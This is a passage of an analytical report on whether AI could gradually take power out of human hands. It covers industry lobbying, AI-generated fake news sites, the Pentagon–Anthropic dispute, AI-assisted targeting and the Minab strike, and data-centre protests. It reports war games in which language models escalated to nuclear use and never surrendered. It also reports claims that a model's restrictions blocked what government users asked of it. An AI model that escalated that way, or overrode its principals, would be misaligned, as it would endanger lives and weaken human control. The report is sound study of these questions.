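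David Sacks, then the White House's adviser on AI, accused Anthropic in October 2025 of using fear to capture regulators. The accusation has some force, because Anthropic already published safety plans, so a law requiring them would cost it less than it would cost a rival that did not publish them. But the heaviest duties in California's law apply only to developers with revenue above $500 million, which includes Anthropic and exclude small competitors, so the law is poorly suited to keeping newcomers out. The June draft from Obernolte and Trahan looks more like a bargain. The four audited companies would have accepted federal inspections in exchange for three years without new state laws on AI development, and a large developer could easily prefer that.

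### Using AI to influence policy

In April 2026 a lawyer at Encode, a group that campaigns for AI safety laws, received an email from a "Michael Chen" asking for comments for an article on an AI bill in Tennessee. Tyler Johnston looked into it for Model Republic's *The reporters at this news site are AI bots* and reported that no such reporter seemed to exist. The news site, Acutus, had published 94 articles in less than four months, some of them attacking the AI industry's critics, without naming any writers or editors. An AI-text detector classified 69% of the articles as wholly AI-generated and another 28% as partly so.

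The site's own code was stronger evidence than the detectors, which make mistakes. It contained a button for generating a draft and a field for suggesting questions to an "AI interviewer". The site's records showed that the automated review of a typical article took 44 seconds from the first correction to the last, and that someone published the article about ten seconds later. The site also published 42 articles that the automated review had rated overall as needing revision.

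It is less certain who paid for the site. Barnett says that an AI company apparently funded it. Model Republic says only that Leading the Future, which it calls OpenAI's super PAC, "appears" to fund it, based on links to Targeted Victory, a consulting firm that works for the network. The shared contractor suggests a connection, but the firm could have been working for another client. Johnston also runs a watchdog group that has long criticised OpenAI.

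Other cases have no known connection to AI companies. *Websites pretending to be local news are boosting Democratic candidates* (Huo, October 2026) described fake local news sites aimed at close House races. Nobody knew who had made them. ChatGPT used the sites in its answers, while Google's products avoided promoting them. Such a site can reach voters who never visit it if a chatbot treats it as an ordinary newspaper.

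AI-written messages can also target legislators and regulators. In an experiment published in 2023, Sarah Kreps and Douglas Kriner of Cornell University sent state legislators about 32,000 emails that looked like letters from constituents, some written by students and the others by GPT-3, a language model from 2020. Legislators answered 17% of the human letters and 15% of the AI ones, so most evidently could not tell them apart. Fake public opinion is older than this technology. New York's attorney general found that nearly 18 million of the 22 million comments sent to a federal agency about internet rules in 2017 were fake, and that broadband companies had paid for 8.5 million of them. Many of those comments repeated the same wording, which made the fraud easier to find, whereas a language model could word each one differently.

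None of these examples shows that AI-generated material has changed a law. If it works, it may first lead officials to stop trusting letters and comments from strangers and rely more on people they have met. Kalla and Broockman's experiment suggests that donors would benefit from this.

### Influence between elections

The crypto industry shows why one election is a poor measure of an industry's power. It spent $40 million against Sherrod Brown in 2024, and he lost. Trump carried Ohio easily that year, so Brown might have lost anyway, but Fairshake, the industry's super PAC, claimed the credit, and legislators had reason to take the threat of similar spending seriously. In July 2025 Congress passed the GENIUS Act, a law on digital currencies that the industry badly wanted. Brown's victory in 2026 made the threat less frightening, but the law remained in place.

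AI companies have no comparable statute. They have done best with the executive branch, which gave them an order against state laws and a Justice Department willing to sue, without their having to win an election or a vote in Congress. Campaign Legal Center presents this as the return on the millions of dollars the industry gave to Trump's inauguration and allied causes. The timing is consistent with this, but the administration favoured deregulation anyway, and no one can know what it would have done without the donations. The next president can also revoke an executive order in a day.

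American findings about campaign money apply poorly to China, where companies cannot fund rival parties and their influence depends on officials who can also ruin them. In Europe, corporate influence is best studied in the period after a law passes, when companies and officials settle the deadlines and technical standards.

Evidence from the United States only modestly supports the lobbying step in the gradual scenario. AI industry money has helped to weaken and delay rules, but it has not stopped states from regulating, and companies with opposing aims have spent heavily against each other. That opposition depends on a few donors and could disappear if the leading developers came to want the same policies. Barnett considers company influence reversible but expects society's dependence on AI to be difficult to undo, and argues that the influence worsens the dependence.

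## Do security arguments lead governments to hand decisions to AI?

AI companies have failed to get Congress to pass a law overriding state rules, but security officials can change how a government uses AI without any new law. A defence secretary can rewrite a contract or put a new model into service by memo. In the gradual scenario, fear of a rival leads such officials to delegate decisions to AI that they would otherwise have made themselves. It is hard to establish that fear is the cause, because AI also saves time and money in offices that face no rival, and officials might delegate for those reasons instead.

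### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

American defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude, Anthropic's AI model, since 2024. A dispute began in autumn 2025, when the Department of War told Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses", according to the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) from the US District Court for the Northern District of California. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept two, on lethal autonomous warfare and on mass surveillance of Americans. It said that Claude was not reliable enough for such warfare, and that existing law did not account for what AI could do in surveillance. In January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the secretary of war, ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" clause in every AI contract.

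On 24 February Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it refused, he would declare it a supply chain risk, a label Congress created to keep saboteurs out of sensitive military systems. Or he might use the Defense Production Act to declare the company essential to national security and compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions. Anthropic refused. On 27 February, over an hour before the deadline, Donald Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products. Hegseth then announced that no military contractor could do any business with the company.

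Two courts have since reached opposite conclusions, under different laws. In August a federal judge in California ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its criticism of the government. The government conceded in that case that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. In September an appeals court in Washington upheld a separate supply chain label by two votes to one. The majority said that Claude's built-in restrictions had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked, and that the president and the secretary must weigh such risks (Stanciuc, 2026, *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*). On 13 October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, and the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* still listed it as ongoing in November.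 Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, says the full court will probably agree to a rehearing, because it has reversed three major rulings in favour of the executive since 2018.

The government's punishment of Anthropic, one of the leading developers, suggests that AI companies were not yet entrenched, since the government should have backed down if they were. Anthropic told the appeals court that it might lose contracts worth hundreds of millions or even billions of dollars. It had little leverage because it could not see the department's prompts to Claude, change a model once the department was using it, or switch it off, so it had no technical way to enforce its limits. Hegseth also told the company that he had many other vendors who had never raised such concerns.

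The US government found it easier to punish Anthropic than to stop using Claude. *Claude AI Helped Bomb Iran. But How Exactly?* (Olson, 2026) cites a Wall Street Journal report that American commanders used Claude in the attack on Iran hours after Trump's ban. Removing it from the Pentagon's systems was going to take months. On 4 March, the day after Hegseth formally labelled the company a risk, one of his under secretaries told Anthropic's chief executive in an email about new contract terms that "we are very close here". By April the National Security Agency was reportedly using Mythos, a newer Anthropic model.

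The America First Policy Institute's *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* argues that a company cannot become embedded in military systems and keep "a private veto over lawful operations". This is a good argument about accountability, since nobody elected Anthropic's chief executive. But Hegseth wanted to remove limits that included one on letting AI kill people without a human decision. The Pentagon's policy requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force, but a secretary can rewrite that policy. In this dispute, more government control over the company also meant more freedom to delegate such decisions to AI.

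At a hearing in May, the two judges who later formed the majority described Claude as unpredictable and "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. The same is true of every language model the Pentagon could buy instead, so this concern would be a reason to delegate less to AI, but here it helped to justify changing supplier.

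Neither Trump's announcement nor Hegseth's mentioned China, and both focused on who commands the armed forces. Rivalry with China mattered mainly through the January strategy memo, which made the clause compulsory and said slow adoption was a greater danger than imperfect alignment. A Chinese developer would have found it much harder to refuse, since Chinese law requires companies to assist state intelligence work and Chinese courts answer to the Party.

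### Maven and the Minab school

The Maven Smart System, made by the American company Palantir, combines satellite pictures, drone video and other intelligence on one screen. In the war with Iran that began on 28 February 2026, the Pentagon relied on it to pick out top-priority targets and help choose weapons for them, senior officials told reporters (Klare, 2026, *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*). The United States and Israel hit 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, nearly double the scale of the opening attack on Iraq in 2003, according to an NPR transcript reproduced in Stealth Edit Watch's *NPR Removes Mention of Bloomberg Journalist's Role*.

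The Pentagon built Maven because it had too few analysts and because it wanted to offset the strengths of rival powers. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* describes how drones over Iraq and Afghanistan recorded far more video than trained analysts could watch. An executive at one satellite company estimated that a single analyst would need 85 years to review one day of its pictures. According to Pirate Wires, the Pentagon's head of AI told a Palantir conference that Maven began as a search for a "third offset", a technology to make up for an enemy's advantage in people or equipment. American planners had mainly China and Russia in mind, but once the system existed, commanders could use it against any opponent. Iran had no comparable system, so the speed of the campaign against it was not a response to Iranian AI.

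On the first day of the war, American missiles struck a primary school in the town of Minab. A United Nations mission counted 157 deaths. In *A US missile killed Iranian schoolchildren four months ago*, Frankel (2026) called it the deadliest reported strike of the war and noted that the full story was still unknown. The Pentagon had not published its findings by late November.

Several explanations have come out through the press:

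- The site had changed, but nobody had adequately updated the military's record of it, according to Chennamkulath (2026), in *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike*.
- Targeting staff missed a note that identified the building as a school, as The Decoder reported.
- The Pentagon had cut its centre for protecting civilians from 40 staff to nine during 2025, and officials told The Intercept (2026) that the nine were not allowed to investigate the strike.
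- Staff relied too much on AI. Bloomberg attributed this to officials involved in the unpublished inquiry, who also blamed old satellite pictures, flawed intelligence and staff cuts. A partisan newsletter, Erfan (2026), in *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children*, summarised that report under a headline that leaves out everything except AI.

Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India. These explanations could all be true. People have also made the same kind of mistake without AI. In 1999 American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, killing three people, because planners had the wrong location for their intended target and military databases still listed the embassy at its old address.

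Maven's accuracy at identifying objects, another often-quoted statistic, is less relevant to Minab, where the record had the building's location right but was wrong about what was inside. Maven identified objects correctly about 60% of the time, and under 30% in bad conditions, compared with 84% for human analysts, according to 2024 Pentagon data cited by Air Force Times.

Automation probably mattered more because it left people less time for each target. Researchers at Georgetown University reported in 2024 that an American army unit using Maven could match the work of the 2003 Iraq targeting staff with about 20 people instead of 2,000. Working around the clock, 2,000 people could spend 48 hours of labour on each of 1,000 targets in one day, while 20 people could spend only 29 minutes on each. No public source gives the number of people who checked targets in the Iran war, and planners had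 surely prepared many of the targets in advance, so this comparison shows only how far the time could shrink.

The American military says that humans make the final decisions, Fox News reported. David Petraeus, a retired general, believes that a human did so at Minab too, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). They are probably right, but a person can approve a target without having decided much. An officer who wants to reject a target needs time to examine it and information from outside the system that proposed it. Colleagues whose job is to object also help, and the Pentagon had just dismissed most of them. In 2024 the Israeli magazine +972 quoted intelligence officers who said they had spent about 20 seconds on each person whom an AI system called Lavender marked for attack in Gaza, mostly to confirm that the target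 was a man. If their account is right, approval had become a formality, but the Israeli army disputed it and said its analysts examined each target independently.

After the reports about Minab, the Pentagon announced a programme to use more AI agents. Some targeting experts told reporters that software could compare each target with public sources such as Google Maps and send anything suspicious to a person, which might have saved the school. But the engineers in Christiano's story also respond to every failure by adding another layer of automated checking. European governments face the same choice, because NATO bought its own version of Maven in 2025.

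### Do people overrule a machine?

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation without enough checking. In a 1999 experiment by Linda Skitka and colleagues, students performed flight tasks on a simulator. Some had only gauges, while others also had a computerised aid that was usually right. When the aid failed to report a problem that the gauges showed, the students who had it missed the problem 41% of the time, compared with 3% for those without it. When the aid recommended something that the gauges contradicted, about two-thirds followed it. The students had nothing at stake, but later studies have found similar errors among professional pilots.

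In a study published in 2024, Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to decide whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile. Participants then received advice from a human analyst or an AI system and could change their answer. People who knew a little about AI were the most likely to trust it too much. Those who knew nothing were slightly suspicious of it, and the bias levelled off among those who knew the most. Training might therefore help, but a short course could leave officers in the group most prone to overtrust. Language models may add to the problem because, as the Brennan Center points out, they can make a false analysis sound persuasive.

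Overruling a machine isn't always safer. In 1988 the American warship *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner and killed 290 people. Its computers had correctly recorded the plane as climbing, but crew members under stress reported that it was descending to attack.

In war games, language models have been poor substitutes for commanders. In the 2024 experiment, five models played national leaders and chose from actions ranging from trade talks to nuclear attack, while another model described the consequences. Fujimoto and Benz note that escalation sometimes came suddenly and was hard to predict. In the later test of 12 models, better reasoning did not reduce the danger. Kenneth Payne of King's College London repeated the exercise in early 2026 with newer models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of his 21 games, and no model surrendered.

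A team led by Max Lamparth of Stanford University had 214 national security experts and several language models play the same war game, a fictional crisis between the United States and China. The models' choices resembled the experts' overall, but the two groups differed in how much violence they treated as appropriate, and the differences depended on the model and its instructions. When the models simulated a discussion among advisers, the advisers agreed far too readily.

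Nobody dies in any of these games, and a model may treat them as fiction. They also test how an AI would behave in command, not whether fear of a rival would lead anyone to put it there. Survey experiments that Horowitz published in 2016 come closer to that second question. Americans became significantly more willing to support developing autonomous weapons when he told them that other countries or armed groups were doing so. He varied the information at random, so the fear itself must have changed their answers. But they were members of the public, and officials with real responsibilities might respond differently.

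### Rules that AI drafts

Governments also delegate work unrelated to war to AI. In January 2026, ProPublica reported that the US Department of Transportation planned to use Google's Gemini to write regulations, which include safety rules for aircraft and gas pipelines. A presenter told staff that the model could do 80% to 90% of the writing. The department's top lawyer said it didn't need perfect rules, or even very good ones, because "we want good enough". He wanted drafts ready for White House review within 30 days. The department had lost about 4,000 of its 57,000 employees since Trump returned to office.

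The officials justified this by its speed. China appears in the administration's general AI strategy, but the department's own reasons would apply even in a country without enemies. Staff can still rewrite a draft, the public can comment on it, and a court can strike down a rule that the agency cannot explain. These safeguards work better when the agency has enough experts to notice a bad draft.

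The United Arab Emirates plans to go further. In April 2025 its cabinet set up an office to build an AI system that would link federal and local laws with court rulings and public services, track the laws' effects, and regularly suggest amendments. The government expects to make laws 70% faster. It cited speed and precision, not a foreign threat. Citizens already had little control over legislation. The country has no elected legislature that can reject a law, so only the rulers and their officials can refuse the AI's suggestions.

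Trump's ban on Anthropic accidentally tested how dependent American agencies had become on one supplier. The government's personnel office blocked Claude the same day, and within a week the Treasury had removed it from its systems. The health department told employees to "understand dependencies and identify potential alternatives". Civilian agencies therefore seem to have used Claude mostly as an office tool that they could replace, often with a rival's model. The ban is weaker evidence of how well they would cope without any AI, because they were not asked to give it up altogether.

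### Both sides of the chip argument

Companies can use national security to argue for opposite policies. Nvidia and Anthropic do so over export controls on AI chips, which don't themselves involve handing decisions to AI, and each company's view of national security matches its commercial interest. Nvidia, which makes the most sought-after chips, says that selling them to China keeps Chinese developers dependent on American technology, whereas a ban pushes them toward Huawei. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, called the controls a failure in 2025. Anthropic says that chips are China's main bottleneck and that selling them gives away the American lead. In January 2026 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, compared such sales to selling nuclear weapons to North Korea.

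The government has acted on both arguments. In April 2025 it stopped Nvidia from selling its H20 chip to China without a licence. That summer it allowed the sales in return for 15% of the revenue. In December Trump approved sales of the much more powerful H200 for a 25% share, but the November 2026 rule on remote access tightened the controls again. China was the stated concern throughout, so that concern can't explain why the policy changed direction. The changes were presumably due to lobbying, trade talks and revenue.

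American companies also disagreed over a proposal to make chip makers serve customers at home before selling to China. Amazon and Microsoft reportedly supported it because they buy large numbers of chips. Nvidia opposed it, and Congress left it out of the annual defence bill in December 2025. If these companies had all wanted the same thing, officials would have heard only one version of what national security required. Delegating decisions to AI is closer to that situation, because most AI suppliers gain when an army or a ministry uses more AI. Anthropic's two restrictions were an exception.

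### What the Cold War left in human hands

In 1961 President Eisenhower warned of the "military–industrial complex", the alliance between the armed forces and their suppliers, and those suppliers did become entrenched. The Pentagon counted 51 main aerospace and defence contractors in the 1990s and five in 2022, and governments now find it very hard to cancel a large weapons programme with factories in dozens of states. Yet rivalry with the Soviet Union, at least as frightening as rivalry with China is today, did not lead the United States to automate the decision to use nuclear weapons. Only the president can order a nuclear attack, and from 1962 engineers added locks to stop anyone else from using the weapons. Even Perimeter, the Soviet system for striking back if the leadership was dead, reportedly left the last step to officers in a bunker.

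Jedlička draws on the historian Alex Roland, who compares a new technology to an open door that people can choose whether to walk through. In the nuclear case, rivalry led governments to spend heavily on preserving that choice. Submarines that could survive a first strike let a president wait and still retaliate, and so reduced the need to let a machine respond in seconds. Armies could do something similar now, for example by hardening their communications so that commanders keep time to think.

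Unlike those weapons, an AI targeting system advises on where to strike, so its supplier influences the decision itself. Governments led the development of nuclear weapons, but private companies lead in AI and earn most of their money from customers outside government. Lockheed Martin, which gets almost three-quarters of its revenue from the US government, could not walk away from the Pentagon as Anthropic did. The boundary around nuclear command may also be moving. Fujimoto and Benz note that nuclear command and communications is one of five priorities in the Pentagon's plan to link all its forces through AI-assisted networks, although even with a faster network, the president could still decide whether to launch.

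### Cause or justification?

The cases differ in what officials handed over and in the reasons they gave:

| Case | What people handed over | Main stated reason | Who could still refuse |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Military contracts | Nothing directly, but Hegseth removed limits on what commanders may delegate | Control over the armed forces | The secretary and his commanders; suppliers, at a high price |
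| Maven | Finding and ranking targets | Too much data, and an edge over rivals | Officers, if they had time and independent information |
| US transport rules | First drafts | Speed | Staff, the public and courts |
| Emirati legislation | Proposals for new laws | Speed and precision | Rulers and officials |
| Chip exports | Nothing | China, on both sides | The president |

Governments do not need a rival to start handing decisions to AI. The transport department and the Emirates began without one, and the Pentagon had so much unwatched drone video that it would have had a reason to automate even if China had been an ally. Cost and speed explain most of these decisions to start using AI.

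Savings don't explain the ultimatum to Anthropic, because an official who cared only about money would have accepted the company's two restrictions. Hegseth instead gave up Claude, which he said had "exquisite capabilities", and accepted months of disruption during a war. He may have acted partly out of anger at a company that criticised the administration, as the California judge concluded. But he also wanted to make sure that no supplier could limit what the military delegates to AI. That is a security argument, although it was mostly about command and only indirectly about China.

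Security arguments also make delegation harder to examine afterwards. In April the Washington appeals court refused to suspend the label on Anthropic, partly because it did not want to manage the Pentagon's access to AI "during an active military conflict". The inquiry into the Minab strike was still unpublished nine months later. By contrast, if a transport department rule led to deaths, the courts and the press could examine how the department had drafted it.

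The fourth step of the scenario is therefore partly right. Fear of a rival rarely prompts governments to start handing decisions to AI, but it weakens the people and rules that would slow the process, most of all in the armed forces. The evidence comes largely from one American administration that also disliked regulation for other reasons, so a different government facing the same rival might keep more of those safeguards.

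## Could protest, strikes and votes still change the course?

Officials who hand decisions to AI, and the companies that want them to, still have to take the public into account. People can vote a government out, stop work, withhold taxes or purchases, block a building site or refuse an order. In the gradual scenario, all these forms of pressure stop working. But each depends on something different, and automation affects some far more than others.

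### What each kind of leverage depends on

| Leverage | What gives it force | What automation does to it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Strikes | Employers lose output | Weakens it most, once machines can do the strikers' work |
| Taxes | Governments need the money | Weakens it as wages supply less of the revenue |
| Consumption | Companies need customers | Weakens it if ordinary people do less of the spending |
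| Refusal by soldiers and officials | Orders need people to carry them out | Removes it wherever machines carry them out |
| Disruption | Companies need land, power and permits | Leaves the need in place, but makes policing easier |
| Votes | Officials leave when they lose | No direct effect, but results need people to enforce them |

Employers could sometimes replace strikers long before AI. In 1981 Ronald Reagan dismissed more than 11,000 striking air traffic controllers and kept planes flying with supervisors, military staff and controllers who had stayed at work. But in October 2024 American dockworkers closed ports from Maine to Texas for three days, and their next contract limited automation. If the ports had already been able to run without dockworkers, the strike would not have closed them, and the workers would have had no leverage.

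Britain's industrial revolution shows how little workers may get when they have neither votes nor bargaining power. Output per worker rose rapidly from about 1790, but wages stagnated for about 40 years. Few workers could vote, and Parliament banned unions for much of that time. *Position* presents this period as a warning about AI. But wages began to rise decades before most working men got the vote, which suggests that employers' need for labour helped workers more than elections did and supports Kulveit's argument about usefulness.

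Refusing to pay a tax can work if enough people owe it. Millions of Britons refused to pay the poll tax in 1990, and the next year the government announced that it would replace the tax. Shoppers also remain powerful as a group, since consumer spending is about 70% of American output, according to Kulveit and colleagues. But a consumer boycott would do less harm to an AI developer that sells mainly to businesses and governments.

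### What makes an election binding

An unemployed clerk's vote counts as much as a surgeon's. Automation would make elections useless only if governments stopped obeying the results or the winners lost the ability to change anything.

The political scientist Adam Przeworski argues that election losers leave office because they may win next time and expect to do worse by fighting than by waiting. James Fearon adds that elections help citizens to coordinate. If a ruler cancels one or ignores the result, everybody learns of it at the same moment and knows that others have too, so a revolt becomes easier to organise. Neither explanation involves work, but both assume that a rebellion would harm the ruler, and automated police could make a rebellion much easier to suppress.

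In December 2024, South Korean President Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law and sent troops to parliament. Crowds got in the way, many soldiers moved slowly, and some commanders did not carry out orders to drag legislators from the chamber. Inside, 190 members voted to end martial law, and Yoon gave in about six hours after his declaration. When the Constitutional Court removed him the following April, it credited the outcome partly to citizens who resisted and to soldiers and police who did their duties passively. Armed drones in place of those soldiers would have followed orders without delay unless someone had designed them to do otherwise.

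Election officials can also refuse, as Georgia's secretary of state, a Republican, did in January 2021 when Donald Trump asked him to "find" 11,780 votes. A government that automated vote counting and certification would need to make sure that someone could still refuse such a request.

The other danger is that elections remain binding but have little effect on policy. A new minister who cannot check the ministry's AI advice may end up with the same policies as the last one. Automation can weaken votes in this way without anybody breaking the law, and protests would do little to stop it. Voters in China cannot replace the national leadership, so they don't have this protection to begin with.

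### Does oil money free a government from its citizens?

The argument that states will stop listening to people relies heavily on a comparison between AI revenue and oil revenue. Kulveit and colleagues use the comparison as an illustration and do not test it. Political scientists have been testing for 25 years whether oil revenue makes states less responsive to their people, and they disagree about the answer.

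In *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (2001), Michael Ross compared 113 countries between 1971 and 1997. Countries that depended more on oil exports were less democratic, even after he allowed for differences in income and religion. For a country as dependent as Nigeria or Kuwait, the loss was about 1.5 points on a ten-point scale of democracy. Ross found some support for several explanations. Low taxes and generous spending may reduce public pressure for democracy, and oil money also pays for soldiers and police. Oil wealth may also fail to bring the education and skilled jobs that have often come before democracy elsewhere.

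Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo objected in 2011 that researchers who compare countries can mistake old differences for the effects of oil. Saudi Arabia, for example, was an absolute monarchy before anyone found oil there. So they followed individual countries over time, some of them back to 1800, and asked whether each became less democratic as its oil income grew. They generally found that it did not, and some of their results linked growing oil income to more democracy.

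Ross and Jørgen Juel Andersen reanalysed Haber and Menaldo's data in 2014 and found that oil's effect on democracy depended on the period. Until the 1970s, foreign companies kept much of the profit from oil. Many governments then nationalised their oil industries, and from about 1980 oil-rich dictatorships were less likely than others to become democracies. The best reading of the evidence so far seems to be that oil helps dictators stay in power once the state itself receives the money, but there is much less sign that it destroys established democracies.

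Norway had parliamentary government from 1884 and votes for all adults from 1913, long before it found its first large oil field in 1969. It kept taxing its people heavily after the discovery, and it saves its oil income in a fund from which governments are supposed to spend only about 3% a year. Venezuela was also a democracy when oil prices soared in the 1970s, and it remained one for another quarter of a century, but elected leaders then dismantled it.

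The period before nationalisation may be the closer parallel to AI in the United States. If AI companies keep most of their profits, a government that loses income tax from workers becomes poorer and more dependent on the companies. Unlike an oil field, the companies can also bargain, because multinationals can shift profits on paper to low-tax countries, as *Position* points out. A government that taxed AI heavily enough to support everyone would escape that problem, but it would look more like a rentier state.

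The findings on oil dictatorships suggest that AI revenue could make China's autocracy last longer, but they are mildly reassuring for Europe and the United States. Oil is an imperfect comparison, though, because Norway still needs its citizens to work, and no country in the oil studies had automated most jobs. The Gulf states come closest to not needing their citizens' labor, because their private sectors rely mostly on foreigners, who cannot vote and whom employers can usually send home.

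### Surveillance and mass movements

Governments can also make protest harder. In *AI-tocracy* (2023), the economists Martin Beraja, Andrew Kao, David Yang and Noam Yuchtman matched more than 9,000 reports of unrest in China with records of almost three million government contracts. After unrest in an area, local authorities bought more facial-recognition software and more high-resolution cameras to use with it.

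It is harder to tell whether the purchases reduced unrest, because officials buy most where they expect it. The economists therefore used the weather, since more people protest on fine days. Fine weather led to less unrest in places that had already bought a lot of the technology than in places that had not. This evidence is indirect, and those places may have tightened control in other ways at the same time. The purchases that unrest prompted also helped the industry grow. In the two years after winning a government contract, suppliers produced about 49% more software products, including products for commercial customers.

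In November 2022, people in many Chinese cities held up blank sheets of paper to protest against Covid lockdowns, despite the surveillance cameras. Police later used phone data and facial recognition to trace some of them, but within weeks of the protests the government dropped most of the restrictions. The protests were not the only reason, since the virus was already spreading and the economy was suffering, but they show that people can still put pressure on a state that monitors them heavily but needs them to work.

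Erica Chenoweth, a political scientist at Harvard University, and Maria Stephan studied 323 campaigns from 1900 to 2006 that aimed to overthrow governments or win independence. They found that 53% of the non-violent campaigns succeeded, compared with 26% of the violent ones. In 2020 Chenoweth reported much lower success rates for campaigns since 2010, at under 34% for non-violent campaigns and 8% for violent ones.

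Governments have become better at repression, but Chenoweth also blames the movements. Peak participation in the average non-violent campaign fell from 2.7% of the population in the 1990s to 1.3% in the 2010s. Organisers also came to rely on marches, which are easy to arrange online, and put less effort into strikes and other ways of withholding cooperation. Automation would push all movements towards marches and away from strikes.

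AI probably explains little of the decline so far, since the decline began before most police forces had AI tools. These campaigns were also trying to bring down whole governments, which is much harder than stopping a construction project or getting a law passed.

### The American backlash

Americans are wary of AI. In a 2025 survey by the Pew Research Center, 50% said they were more concerned than excited about its growing use in daily life, up from 37% in 2021, and only 10% were more excited than concerned. Gallup found the same year that 80% wanted rules on AI safety and data security even if those rules slowed development. Opinion varies by country, and in South Korea Pew found that only 16% were more concerned than excited.

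People can hold such views for years without acting on them. Data centres, the buildings full of computers that run AI, gave Americans something nearby to oppose. A data centre needs land, water, electricity and permits, so a county board can stop one without waiting for Congress. Fortune (2026) reported that the number of opposition groups grew from 396 at the end of 2025 to 833 three months later.

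The number of projects they have stopped depends on who is counting, and how:

| Period | Projects | Planned investment | What the figures include |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All of 2025 | Not given here | $156 billion | Blocked or delayed |
| January to March 2026 | At least 75 | About $130 billion | Blocked or delayed |
| April to June 2026 | 45 | $68 billion | Blocked or delayed |
| July to September 2026 | 16 | $64 billion | Cancelled only |

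The 2025 figure comes from TechRadar's *$130 billion worth of AI data center projects were cancelled or delayed* (2026). The figures for the first and second quarters are from Data Center Watch, the first published in its *Q1 2026* (2026) and the second reported in TechSpot's *AI data center boom hits growing resistance* (2026). The last row comes from another research firm, Relae, and is not comparable with the others because it leaves out delays. Local governments stopped 11 of the 16 projects in that row by refusing permission or banning them through zoning, and developers withdrew the other five, according to McLaren's *Data center cancellations double* (2026). The total for the same quarter a year earlier was seven.

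Data Center Watch sells reports on political risk, so it has some incentive to make the opposition look strong. A delayed project may still open, and a developer that loses in one county can try another. Still, the cancellations alone are too many to dismiss.

State governments have also acted. In the first six weeks of 2026 legislators filed more than 300 bills on data centres, and 14 states had proposals for statewide bans or pauses. According to Data Center Watch, Maine came within one House vote of imposing the first statewide ban. On 14 July New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, ordered the first statewide moratorium. It pauses environmental permits for new data centres that would use at least 50 megawatts, according to ECOS, an association of state environmental agencies. Texas's Republican governor, Greg Abbott, also acted, pausing new connections to the state's electricity grid and ordering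 an audit.

Some local governments now restrict data centres pre-emptively. Data Center Watch's *Briefing 09/24/2026* (2026) describes a county in Arkansas that banned data centre construction until 2031 because of its limited water supply, although nobody had proposed a project there. Superior, Wisconsin, adopted a one-year moratorium after Google announced plans for a $2 billion data centre across the state line in Minnesota.

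*Voters favored limiting data center development* (Bonatesta, 2026) reported that voters sided with limiting data centres in 40 of 41 local ballot contests in November 2026. They approved five complete bans, 12 partial bans and three six-month moratoriums, and refused to rezone land for data centres in Ohio and Nevada. Nine of the 40 results were not legally binding. Such measures also tend to reach the ballot where opponents are already well organised, so the results overstate opposition across the country. They still show that a local majority can defeat some of the world's richest companies. The effect on who wins office is less clear, because the midterm results had many other causes.

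This leverage should last longer than the power to strike, because a fully automated company would still need land and electricity. But many opponents worry about electricity bills, water and noise, and a developer might win them over by paying for its own power station. Blocking a data centre also doesn't prevent a county's tax office from using AI that runs on computers a thousand miles away. Local victories can therefore slow the industry's growth, but they do little to stop governments from delegating decisions to it.

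Europeans have won similar fights. In the Dutch town of Zeewolde, a local party that opposed a huge Meta data centre came first in the council election of March 2022, and Meta abandoned the project that summer.

### Is anyone blocking protest?

People in the United States can still protest against AI companies. In July 2026, hundreds marched between the San Francisco offices of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind (Hunter, 2026, *Photos*). On 19 November, the day Anthropic first sold shares to the public, more than 100 people gathered outside its headquarters. KQED's *Four Arrests in San Francisco Protest Outside Anthropic Headquarters After IPO* (2026) reports that some wanted a ban on AI that designs its own successors, and that the crowd included a researcher who had resigned from Anthropic in September.

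Police arrested about four of the protesters. *S.F. protesters arrested at Anthropic HQ during IPO day* (Pho, 2026) reports that they had blocked the doors and that police planned to ticket and release them. *Student Activists Arrested After 'Occupying' Entrance to DC Office for AI Lobbyists* (LaChance, 2026), a post on a conservative blog, describes similar arrests in Washington in August. Arrests for blocking an entrance are routine at American protests, and many activists seek them for the publicity.

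These protests are also small, with crowds of a few hundred, so the companies have had little need to suppress them. A movement that matched the average in Chenoweth's data for the 2010s, 1.3% of the population, would bring out about 4.5 million Americans.

Surveillance is a more serious concern. Police in Philadelphia scanned social media for posts opposing AI data centres, according to a law enforcement document described in *Philly Cops Admit That They’re Tracking “First Amendment Activity” Critical of AI* (Sledge and Biddle, 2026). The First Amendment protects such posts, and reading public ones is usually legal, but people may keep quiet if they think the police are recording their names. *AI Seeks Government-Sanctioned Spying on Dissenters* (Boguslaw, 2026) reported that AI industry groups have lobbied for data centres to count as "critical infrastructure" and for companies and federal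 agencies to exchange more information about American citizens. Companies do face real attacks, but these measures could also cover peaceful critics.

The Trump administration already has a broader tool, a presidential directive that an article in Techdirt's *domestic terrorism* collection describes as the legal basis for a wave of terrorism prosecutions of left-wing protesters. Local police have taken up the same language. *How Local Cops Are Running With Trump's NSPM-7 Attacks on Antifa* (Sledge, 2026) found that some had accused a long-established legal aid group of belonging to a conspiracy. None of these cases concerned AI. But Trump has called opposition to data centres a "China PR thing", a claim that experts told PolitiFact was exaggerated. If officials came to treat local objectors as agents of a rival country, the fourth step of the scenario would help bring about the third.

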